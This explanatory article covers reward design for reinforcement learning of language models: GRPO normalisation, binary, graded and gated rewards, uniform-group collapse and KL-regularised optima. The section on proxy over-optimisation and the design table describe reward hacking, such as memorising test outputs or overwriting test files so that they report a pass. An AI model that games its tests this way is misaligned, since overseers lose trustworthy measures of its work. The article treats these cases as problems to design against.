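# Reward shaping design: graded, binary and gated rewards in reinforcement learning

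## How a reward becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores what it did, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Designers seldom have a rule that measures exactly what people want, and a rule that rewards only complete success can leave an untrained system with nothing to learn from. They therefore adjust the reward by giving credit for partial success, capping the score, or rewarding one thing only if another condition is met. These adjustments are called reward shaping. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, use the term for changes that speed up learning or steer behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy". In practice, the term is used more loosely. For example, their survey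 also counts a reward for short answers as shaping, though such a reward can easily change which answer is best.

Much of the current work concerns large language models, and text generation fits the scheme easily. The model is the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. Each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and a complete answer is a rollout. The reward usually arrives once, after the last token. It may come from a reward model (a network trained on human preferences to score answers) or from a verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is correct).

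For example, a model might be learning to write programs. Each prompt describes a task, and ten automatic tests check the resulting program. The primary goal is to pass the tests. Speed is a secondary goal and has no value if the program gives wrong answers. The program must also compile and leave the test files unchanged. These requirements form a validity condition, which an output must meet before its score means anything.

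### The policy gradient

The model writes $n$ programs $o_1, \dots, o_n$ for a prompt $q$, and each receives a reward. Nobody can differentiate a test suite, so the algorithm cannot ask how a small change to the code would have changed the score. It does something cruder. For each program it computes the direction in which the model's parameters $\theta$ would have to move to make that same program more likely, and then it moves some way along that direction, or against it, depending on how well the program scored:

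$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability the policy assigns to program $o_i$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction just described. The advantage $A_i$ is how much better the program scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the program more likely and a negative one less likely. In this formula, the reward function affects the model only through the $A_i$.

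With raw rewards of 1 and 0, the update would raise the probability of every passing program but would lower the probability of failing ones only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the program being scored makes individual updates much less noisy without changing the average update. Common algorithms differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline.

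### The group as its own baseline

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, call it the de facto standard for training language models to reason. The baseline in GRPO is the average reward of the whole group, meaning all the attempts at the same prompt. The algorithm then divides by the spread:

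$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Suppose the model writes a group of four programs (DeepSeek used groups of 64), one passes all the tests, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides by $n-1$ rather than $n$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token in a program receives that program's advantage, whether its line is good or bad. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so GRPO's advantages show only how each program compares with the others in its group, not whether the whole group was good or bad.

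Two facts follow from the formula, and much of reward design under GRPO depends on them.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator $r_i - \mu$ is zero and the group contributes no update, whether all four programs passed or all four failed. The denominator $\sigma$ is also zero, so implementations either set the advantage to zero, as *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does, or add a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to $\sigma$. Such groups are common enough in practice to cause problems.

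The other fact is that multiplying every reward by a positive constant $a$, or adding a constant $b$ to every reward, changes nothing. The mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Rewards of 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure are therefore the same design as rewards of 1 and 0, or 100 and 0. A designer also cannot make hard tasks count for more by giving them larger rewards, because each prompt has its own group and the division cancels the increase. Lin and colleagues multiply all the advantages of a group by a common weight. A separate division for each group would cancel this weight, so they divide by a single number for the whole batch of prompts instead.

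### Small differences at full size

The same algebra also magnifies trivial differences in reward. If four programs all fail and the reward function gives one of them 0.001 for some incidental reason, the rewards are 0.001, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. That failure is reinforced as strongly as a real success would have been. The effect fades only when the spread of the rewards shrinks towards the size of $\varepsilon$ (one millionth in some software).

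Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on language-model agents that attempt multi-step tasks and at first seldom succeed. The agents earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every rollout in a group fails, all receive the same task reward, so the extra reward can supply most of the differences between them. With the extra reward's coefficient set at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached roughly ±7 to ±9 with no trend, and the task success rate ended at 1% or lower in all three runs. Four rollouts alone could not produce advantages that large, but the software pooled every step of every rollout, up to 200 samples, into one group. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents matched those trained without the extra reward. This is a preprint by one researcher, on models of at most 8 billion parameters,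 but the result agrees with the algebra.

Dividing by the standard deviation may still help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that it enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of 7.9, whereas each success gets 1 when half the attempts succeed. Ge and colleagues argue that this is useful. They show that, for a binary reward, the normalised gradient is the plain gradient divided by the reward's standard deviation, which amounts to taking larger steps on prompts where the objective curves gently and smaller steps where it curves sharply. On mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned better with the division, but they could not tell the variants apart at 7 billion. Their theory assumes one correct answer per question and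 a reward that measures only correctness. Wang's problem came from a second reward that took over when the first gave no signal, so the two results are compatible.

### Order and spacing

The invariance holds for the reward as a whole but not for its parts. Suppose the reward is a correctness score plus a speed score. A correct but slow program gets 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and a wrong but fast one gets 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. Doubling the speed score changes the totals to 1.2 and 1.8, so the wrong program now gets the higher reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) includes a general version of this reversal and, as a remedy, normalises each component separately before adding them up.

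The spacing between rewards matters even when their order stays the same. If four programs receive rewards of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, the runner-up has an advantage of +0.89, and training makes it more likely. If the rewards are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the ranking is the same, but the runner-up is now below the group mean. Its advantage is −0.42, and training makes it less likely. GRPO advantages therefore depend on how the reward ranks the rollouts in a group and on the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not on the reward's units.

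### The critic and the KL penalty

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network, the critic. The critic learns to predict the reward that the policy will earn from a given point onward, and the advantage is the difference between the reward actually earned and that prediction. PPO also clips the update: once the probability of an action has moved by more than a set fraction (20%, say) in the favoured direction, the incentive to move it further disappears. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* explains that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, which adds memory and compute, and that it has to learn a value for every token when only the last one receives a score. A critic can still give a nonzero advantage when every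 attempt at a prompt earns the same reward, as long as it predicted a different reward, so the rule that uniform groups give no training signal applies only to GRPO and its relatives.

Both algorithms often come with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This discourages strange outputs that a reward model happens to overrate. PPO pipelines for language models usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, so making the reward ten times larger makes the penalty ten times weaker by comparison. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, outside the advantage, so the scale of the reward does not affect it. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations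 omit the penalty when the reward comes from a verifier, and Ge and colleagues cite studies in which training went faster and better without it. The reward function alone then determines how the policy changes, with no term to keep it near its starting point.

### When the proxy and the goal come apart

Ten tests are a proxy for a correct program, meaning a measurable stand-in for the goal. At first the test score and the quality of the programs rise together, because a model that can barely program must program better to pass more tests. Later it may find easier ways to pass, such as recognising the ten test inputs and returning the expected outputs from a list. Proxy over-optimisation means raising the measured reward past the point where the intended goal improves. Doing so by exploiting a flaw in the reward is called reward hacking. Yang and colleagues retell a well-known case from a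 boat-racing game, where the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It learned to circle a small area collecting the same items instead of finishing the race. They also report a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that, when a system selects its outputs by a proxy score, true performance rises to a single peak and then declines.

GRPO does not correct for a reward that favours cheating. If one program in four passes by returning memorised outputs and the other three are honest attempts that fail, the cheating program gets the advantage of 1.73. Rescaling the reward will not help, for the reason given above. The designer has to change the reward so that the honest programs score higher than the cheating one.

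"Saturation" has two meanings. In reinforcement learning with a bounded reward, it is the state in which nearly all rollouts earn the same top reward, so the reward no longer distinguishes them. Whether this happens depends on the policy and the tasks. Ten tests that separate a policy's programs well early in training may all pass a week later. "Saturation" can also refer to the flat ends of a squashing function, an S-shaped curve such as the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which designers use to map an unbounded score to the range from 0 to 1 (capping the scores of reward models is one use). These flat ends are present from the start of training and don't depend on how good the policy is.

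Under GRPO, exact ties produce no update, but a squashing function mostly produces near-ties, which the normalisation stretches out again. For example, raw scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A sigmoid turns those scores into 0.9933, 0.9975, 0.9991 and 0.9997, which give advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The signal is as large overall as before, but the gaps at the top are narrower and the worst program is further from the rest. An $\varepsilon$ of one millionth starts to suppress the differences only when raw scores reach about 15.

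### Three designs for one task

Let $k$ be the number of tests that report a pass, let $s$ be a speed score between 0 and 1, and let $v$ be 1 if the program meets the validity condition and 0 otherwise.

A binary reward is 1 if $k = 10$ and 0 otherwise. A graded or dense reward, such as $k/10$, also separates better failures from worse ones. The reward $k/10$ is bounded between 0 and 1 and is given once, at the end, but a dense reward can also be given along the way. *DeepSeekMath* tried a variant that scores each step of a solution and gives every token the sum of the normalised scores of the steps not yet finished at that token.

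A gate is a rule that gives a reward only if a stated condition holds. It can withhold reward for a secondary goal until the primary one is met, for example by giving 1 plus a speed bonus of $0.5s$ when $k = 10$ and 0 otherwise. It can also enforce validity, by giving $v \cdot k/10$. The table applies each rule to four programs.

| Program | Binary | Graded | Speed bonus gated on passing | Graded, gated on validity |
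|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes 10 of 10, speed 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| B: passes 10 of 10, speed 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| C: passes 6 of 10, speed 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D: overwrites the tests, which then report 10 of 10, speed 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

A reward can also have more than one gate. A rule that grants the primary reward and the speed bonus only when $k = 10$ and $v = 1$ gives A 1.4, B 1.1, and both C and D 0.

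## Why binary rewards stop teaching

With a binary reward, how much GRPO can learn from a prompt depends mostly on one number, the probability $p$ that the policy succeeds on it. The average reward is $p$. Because $r^2 = r$ when $r$ is 0 or 1, the average of $r^2$ is also $p$, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends. Putting the mean $p$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ into the GRPO formula gives the advantages:

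$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The algorithm estimates $p$ from the fraction of successes in the group, so a lone success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ however hard the prompt is.

Large advantages for rare outcomes do not make up for their rarity. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) write the GRPO update for a prompt as a weight times the difference between the average gradient of the successes and that of the failures. The weight is the share of successes, $p$, times their advantage, which gives $p\sqrt{(1-p)/p} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, 0.22 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.14 at $p = 0.02$, so the signal weakens well before $p$ reaches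 0 or 1, where it disappears.

It disappears when all $G$ rollouts in a group agree. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a uniform group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success probability $p$ | Variance | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Chance that 8 rollouts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | +7.00 | −0.14 | 85% |
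| 0.2 | 0.16 | +2.00 | −0.50 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | +0.50 | −2.00 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.23 | −4.36 | 66% |

The last column is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so a policy that almost never writes a working program (cold start) has the same problem as one that almost always does (saturation). At a cold start, the policy lacks a signal it badly needs, and partial credit for better failures is one way to supply it. But on a saturated prompt there is little left to learn, so the main loss is the computing time spent on it.

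Many groups can be uniform even when the average success rate is moderate. If a policy always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its average is 0.5, yet every group is uniform. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the chance of a uniform group, averaged over prompts, is never lower than its value at the average $p$. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the chance curves upwards in $p$. In one of their runs, with groups of four, 69% of 800 logged groups were uniform, with 55% all wrong and 14% all right. A policy with a 25% chance of success on each prompt would have produced 32% uniform groups.

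### How often groups agree

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an anonymous conference submission from 2026, introduces a measure of this, the Advantage Collapse Rate. It is the share of groups in a training batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically one millionth. The experiments used six of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 500 mathematics problems of medium difficulty and groups of eight. The rate averaged 45% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest.

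The submission also links the collapse rate to stalled training. Across 245 runs with different model sizes, problem difficulties and group sizes, the collapse rate over the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. A rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with a final accuracy about 3 points lower. This is limited evidence of cause, because small models fail more uniformly and would score lower anyway. In another of the submission's experiments, raising the sampling temperature (the randomness with which the model picks tokens) from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the collapse rate from 0.30 to 0.05, but final accuracy fell from 66% to 54%. A lower collapse rate helps only if the model can learn something useful from the differences in reward within a group.

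*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider range, with uniform groups making up 30% to 99% of each batch. They were most common at the start of training and near its end. Generating rollouts took about half the time of each training step, so a mostly uniform batch wastes a lot of computation.

Many of these groups are uniform only because they are small. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a partly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model was sampled four times per prompt, all the answers were correct on 35.3% of prompts, but with 256 samples per prompt this fell to 10.2%. So on about 25% of prompts, the model sometimes fails, but the group of four contained no failures.

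In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The data were too easy for the model, which already solved 82.5% of the MATH test problems before training. Its score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder contest, rose only from 21.5% to 26.6%. The same model reached 54.1% when trained with GRPO on a harder set. However, the harder set was also larger, and they reported the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability over possible tokens) but not how many groups were uniform. The comparison therefore shows that easy data held the model back, but not how much of the difference came from vanished advantages. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), ordinary training on saturated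 problems changed the average score over five mathematics benchmarks by only 0.1 points.

### Discarding uniform groups

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from DAPO, a training system Yu and colleagues published in 2025. As Le and colleagues describe it, the algorithm draws prompts, generates a group of rollouts for each, discards the uniform groups and repeats until the batch holds only mixed ones. If every prompt had $p = 0.95$ and each group had eight rollouts, it would discard about two-thirds of the groups and have to generate about 1,520 to fill a batch of 512.

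Le and colleagues compared dynamic sampling with GRPO on a model with 8 billion parameters. When both took the same number of gradient steps, dynamic sampling used roughly three to five times as many rollouts and did about as well, scoring 85.0% against GRPO's 83.0% on MATH-500 and 27.1% against 28.3% on the 2024 AIME. When both used the same number of rollouts, dynamic sampling did much worse, scoring 68.2% on MATH-500 and 12.1% on the AIME. Le and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the result makes sense. GRPO already gives uniform groups an advantage of zero, so both algorithms learn from a similar number of mixed groups given the same rollouts, and dynamic sampling only spreads those groups over fewer updates.

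Discarding a uniform group therefore adds no information to GRPO. It saves the computation of a useless update, and any new information comes from the extra rollouts that refill the batch. GRESO, another method in the same comparison, uses a prompt's history to predict that its group will be uniform and skips the prompt before generating anything, which can save rollouts too. However, it performed much worse than GRPO at 8 billion parameters with an equal number of rollouts.

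Filtering matters more for algorithms that would otherwise learn from uniform groups. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with Reinforce, the classical policy-gradient algorithm, which here used the raw reward as the advantage. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so when every answer in a group was wrong, Reinforce made all of them less likely. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, Reinforce scored 53.9% and GRPO 56.3% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 24.2% and 28.4% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

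To find the cause, they changed Reinforce one feature at a time. Removing prompts on which every answer was wrong raised the training reward most. Removing prompts on which every answer was correct did not help much, and dividing by the standard deviation added little once both kinds were gone. A version that removed both kinds scored 56.4% and 28.5%, level with GRPO. They concluded that GRPO outperforms Reinforce mainly because it discards prompts on which every answer is wrong.

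One of the paper's results does not fit this explanation well. Subtracting the group mean also sets the advantages of every uniform group to zero, yet Reinforce with only that change did not earn more reward. Removing groups may also change how many rollouts the loss averages over, and hence the size of each update, which could account for part of the gain. The experiment is good evidence that all-wrong groups can do harm when the algorithm penalises them at full strength, but weaker evidence about why GRPO works.

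### Getting rollouts that disagree

A uniform group contains no example of the other outcome, and the only way to find one is to generate different rollouts. *Reinforce-Ada* does this by sampling each prompt in rounds. In its balanced version, which needs two correct and two incorrect answers for a group of four, the procedure is:

1. Generate several answers to every prompt that is still active.
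2. Retire a prompt once it has two correct and two incorrect answers.
3. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, with at most 32 answers per prompt.
4. Pick four answers for the update, half of them correct if possible, and subtract the average reward of all the answers collected.

The last step matters because the chosen four are half correct by design, so their average would be the same whether the policy solves a prompt half the time or once in 20 attempts.

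If the model solves a prompt with probability $p = 0.95$, four attempts include a failure 19% of the time, and 32 attempts include one 81% of the time. At $p = 0.999$, even 32 attempts include a failure only 3% of the time. Drawing more attempts can therefore recover a training signal from prompts that only look saturated, but rarely from those the model almost always solves. *Reinforce-Ada* typically scored 1 to 3 points higher than GRPO on mathematics benchmarks after the same number of training steps, but it generated up to 32 answers per prompt, compared with four for GRPO.

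Liang and colleagues change how the model samples. Their method, Mixed-CUTS, generates 16 rollouts, eight of them normally. In the other eight, after the first few tokens, it looks at the five likeliest next tokens, drops any with a probability below 3%, and picks among the rest with equal chances. The variance of the combined group is

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mu_1 - \mu_2\right)^2$$

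where $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_2^2$ are the means and variances of the two halves. If all eight normal rollouts succeed and six of the other eight do, the variance is 0.11, and the group produces an update. Liang and colleagues also claim that a signal survives when every rollout is correct. With a binary reward their own formula rules this out, since both means are 1 and both variances are zero.

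After training on MATH, Mixed-CUTS reached 41.7% on the 2025 AIME, 15.1 points above GRPO. After training on the harder set, it scored only 1.9 points above GRPO's 54.1%. A designer who can get harder problems should probably try them first.

When harder problems are scarce, failure-prefix conditioning can make the old ones harder. It has the policy continue from the opening of an earlier failed attempt, so success is less certain. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, this worked about as well as training on newly collected problems of medium difficulty. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) also adds failures, by having a model generate negative examples. These methods give the algorithm contrasts that the original group did not contain.

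### Learning from a unanimous verdict

When every rollout in a group gets the same binary reward, the group still shows whether the policy got the prompt right every time or wrong every time. GRPO loses this information when it subtracts the group's mean reward. Several methods restore it without generating more rollouts, but they cannot use the verifier's scores to tell which rollout was better, because the scores are all the same.

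Le and colleagues use the entropy of each token to decide how strongly to reinforce it. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the policy's distribution at token $t$, which is high where the model was unsure what to write next. For a uniform group, their method, RL-ZVP, sets

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if every rollout is correct} \\ -\alpha\left(\max_k H_k - H_t\right) & \text{if every rollout is wrong} \end{cases}$$

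where $\alpha$ is a constant and the maximum runs over the tokens of the same rollout. In correct answers, uncertain tokens get the most credit, on the theory that these are the points where the reasoning could have gone another way. In wrong answers, uncertain tokens get the smallest penalty, so that the policy remains free to try those branches again.

With the same number of rollouts as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks by 2.8 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 5.2 points for one with 8 billion. It also beat dynamic sampling on most benchmarks when dynamic sampling had several times as many rollouts. The gains ranged from under 1 point on one benchmark to 8.6 on another. The method may reduce the diversity of the policy's answers, since it keeps reinforcing correct answers to problems the policy already solves every time.

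Heckel and colleagues give hard prompts more weight. In their simplest scheme, with $\hat p$ the fraction of successes in the group, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \hat p}{\hat p}$$

When each reward's difference from the group mean is divided by that mean, every failure gets −1, and one success among eight gets +7. If every rollout in a group fails, the formula gives 0/0, so the scheme assigns −1 to each of them. A prompt with success rate $p$ then has weight $1 - p$ instead of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the weight is greatest for the hardest prompts and falls to zero for prompts the model always solves.

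Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a success rate of 2.5%. GRPO levelled off at about 74%, and the new weighting reached about 80%. The curves separated only after 150 to 200 steps, when the remaining failures were concentrated on hard prompts. A scheme that weighted all prompts equally did no better than GRPO. They found no meaningful difference on models that had already learned to reason from worked examples and started at success rates of 30% to 40%, so the new weighting is useful mainly for training from scratch.

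The anonymous submission on advantage collapse proposes adding virtual reward samples when too many groups in a batch have identical rewards. The algorithm adds them to each such group before computing its mean and standard deviation. The added rewards are below 1 for an all-correct group and small but positive for an all-wrong group. They have no corresponding text, so they change only the advantages of the real rollouts.

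In effect, the algorithm only gives each rollout in a uniform group a fixed advantage, which is positive if the group is all correct and negative if it is all wrong. The size of the advantage depends on the collapse rate. For example, with eight rollouts and a collapse rate of 0.5, the algorithm adds six invented rewards. In an all-correct group, these run from 6/7 down to 1/7, and every real rollout gets an advantage of +0.73. In an all-wrong group, they run from 0.1 down to about 0.017, and every real rollout gets −0.73. The choice of 0.1 as the top value makes no difference because the normalisation cancels it.

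*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports that virtual samples improve on GRPO by 4 to 6 points, averaged over seven benchmarks, but the baseline was weak. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% before training, 71.8% after GRPO and 77.4% with virtual samples. The GSM8K result therefore shows only that virtual samples lowered the score less than GRPO did. A drop on such easy problems after both kinds of training suggests a fault in the training set-up or in the scoring.

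### The fixed baseline and its 45-point gain

The simplest way to preserve the success-or-failure signal is to drop the group mean and set $A = 2r - 1$, which gives every success +1 and every failure −1. Nie and colleagues call this the sign advantage. It is equivalent to subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result.

How can a group of nothing but failures teach a policy to succeed? Write $q = 1 - p$ for the probability of failure. Averaged over failed rollouts, the gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla q / q = -\nabla p / q$. An all-wrong group turns up with probability $q^G$, and the advantage of −1 reverses the sign, so the average contribution of such groups is

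$$q^G \cdot \frac{\nabla p}{q} = q^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

On average, this raises $p$, and with it the chance $1 - q^G$ that at least one of $G$ attempts succeeds. But any one group lowers the probability of the particular wrong answers it contains, and when $p$ is small, most of the freed probability may well go to other wrong answers. When $p$ is zero, the average contribution is zero too. The weakest model that Nie and colleagues tried, with 2 billion parameters, scored 17.4% both before and after training.

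The main result comes from training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with groups of four. Over seven random seeds, the sign advantage averaged 73.8% and normalised GRPO averaged 28.4%. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

That last number is suspiciously low, because in the appendix the same untrained model solves 81.4% of a sample of 200 GSM8K questions when it has up to 512 tokens per answer. The model could already do most of the arithmetic, so something else must have lowered its score in the main evaluation. During training, answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the scoring program looked for the final answer after a particular marker. Most likely, many answers were cut off or lacked the marker, and much of the 45-point gain came from learning to finish within the limit and in the right format. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) raises a similar doubt about earlier work on training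 with a single example, where most of the reported gains came from correcting the format of answers.

The gap is smaller in every other test in the paper. On the 200 questions in the appendix, GRPO scored 85.3% and the sign advantage 93.2%, with one trained model each. With groups of eight on the full test set, the scores were 81.7% and 85.8%. On MATH-500 with groups of eight, GRPO was ahead, 32.3% to 29.3%, although the three runs with the sign advantage ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%. Nie and colleagues limit their claim to small groups. They did not compare their method with dynamic sampling.

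Their calculations also suggest that GRPO loses less than the gap implies. For a prompt with $p = 0.25$ and groups of four, the average update is $2\nabla p$ with the sign advantage and $1.43\nabla p$ with normalised GRPO. Both updates point in the same direction because the mixed groups already provide that direction. The fixed baseline changes the size of the step and the noise around it. Nie and colleagues argue that covering uniform groups matters more than the average size of the update. They point out that another of their variants scored higher than GRPO despite a smaller average update, although all of these scores come from the same doubtful evaluation.

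The sign advantage uses exactly the same weights as an older method, Reinforce with rewards of 1 and −1. In the experiments of Xiong, Yao and colleagues, that method did worse than GRPO on both models, apparently because of groups in which every answer was wrong. The two results may be compatible. If failed answers share a fault that the policy can easily avoid, such as running too long, then making all of them less likely removes the fault. Failed attempts at a hard mathematics problem have less in common, so making them less likely may add mostly noise.

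## What a binary reward cannot distinguish

Even when a group contains both successes and failures, a binary reward only separates the successes from the failures. An elegant proof, a clumsy one, a lucky guess and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts all receive a reward of 1. The reward therefore doesn't determine which kind of success the policy will end up producing.

### Infinitely many best policies

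Suppose the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) can write three correct answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01. The probability of a wrong answer is 0.59, so the model's average reward is 0.41. Any policy that puts all its probability on the three correct answers earns the maximum average reward of 1, however it divides the probability among them. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that there are infinitely many such policies and that all have the same average reward.

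A KL penalty breaks the tie. Let $a$ be the base model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The policy then maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, a)$$

and a standard result gives the unique best distribution:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} a(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

With a binary reward, the exponential multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and does not change the probabilities of wrong answers before normalization. The three correct answers therefore stay in the ratio 30 : 10 : 1 at every $\beta$. Their total probability is 0.65 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 at $\beta = 0.25$, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero. In that limit, their probabilities are 0.732, 0.244 and 0.024, which are the original probabilities divided by their total, 0.41.

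This limit is the base model conditioned on success. One could sample from it by running the base model and throwing away every wrong answer. Dymetman shows that this policy has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of all policies that never fail. The table compares it with three other policies.

| Probabilities of the three correct answers | Average reward | KL from base model | $J_\beta$ at $\beta = 0.1$ |
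|---|---|---|---|
| 0.732, 0.244, 0.024 (base model conditioned on success) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.911 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.880 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.839 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 4.61 | 0.539 |

At $\beta = 0$ all four tie again, so the penalty has to be small without disappearing.

How often the policy should succeed depends on the base model's success rate as well as on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.455$, the best policy succeeds 90% of the time on a prompt that the base model solves 50% of the time, but only 50% of the time on one that the base model solves 10% of the time. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating $\beta$ from it, which requires an estimate of the base model's rate.

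### How training concentrates on one answer

Without a penalty, the path that training takes determines which of the tied policies it reaches. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable score (a logit) for each answer, with the wrong answers lumped together as one. If $p$ is the total probability of success and $\pi_i$ the probability of correct answer $i$, gradient ascent on the average reward raises that answer's score at a rate of

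$$\pi_i\,(1 - p)$$

The policy samples likely answers more often, so training reinforces them more. At the start, the first answer's score rises three times as fast as the second's and thirty times as fast as the third's. By the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time, the three answers have probabilities of about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.003. If training continues, the first answer's probability eventually approaches 1.

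With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this path, because it multiplies the average update for a prompt by a single positive number. A real language model shares its parameters across answers and prompts, so the numbers will differ, but answers that are already likely will still have an advantage.

### Why a weak penalty may not prevent it

In principle, any penalty above zero makes the spread-out policy the better one. Dymetman gives two reasons why training may still not find it. The model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, which he calls the misspecification gap. Gradient ascent may also fail to find the best policy even when the model can represent it.

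The first problem follows from how the objective compares two policies with success rates $\mu$ and $\mu'$:

$$J_\beta(\pi') - J_\beta(\pi) = (\mu' - \mu) - \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, a) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, a)\right]$$

When $\beta$ is small enough, a slight difference in success rate outweighs a large difference in distance from the base model. One of Dymetman's examples compares two policies. The first succeeds 93% of the time and closely matches the conditioned base model. The second succeeds 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on a single answer, and it has the higher objective when $\beta$ is below about 0.064. This would not matter if the policy could reach the conditioned base model itself, which has a higher objective than both. But a language model writes one token at a time, so to match that distribution it must get the proportions right wherever two answers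 diverge, which is much harder than memorising one correct answer.

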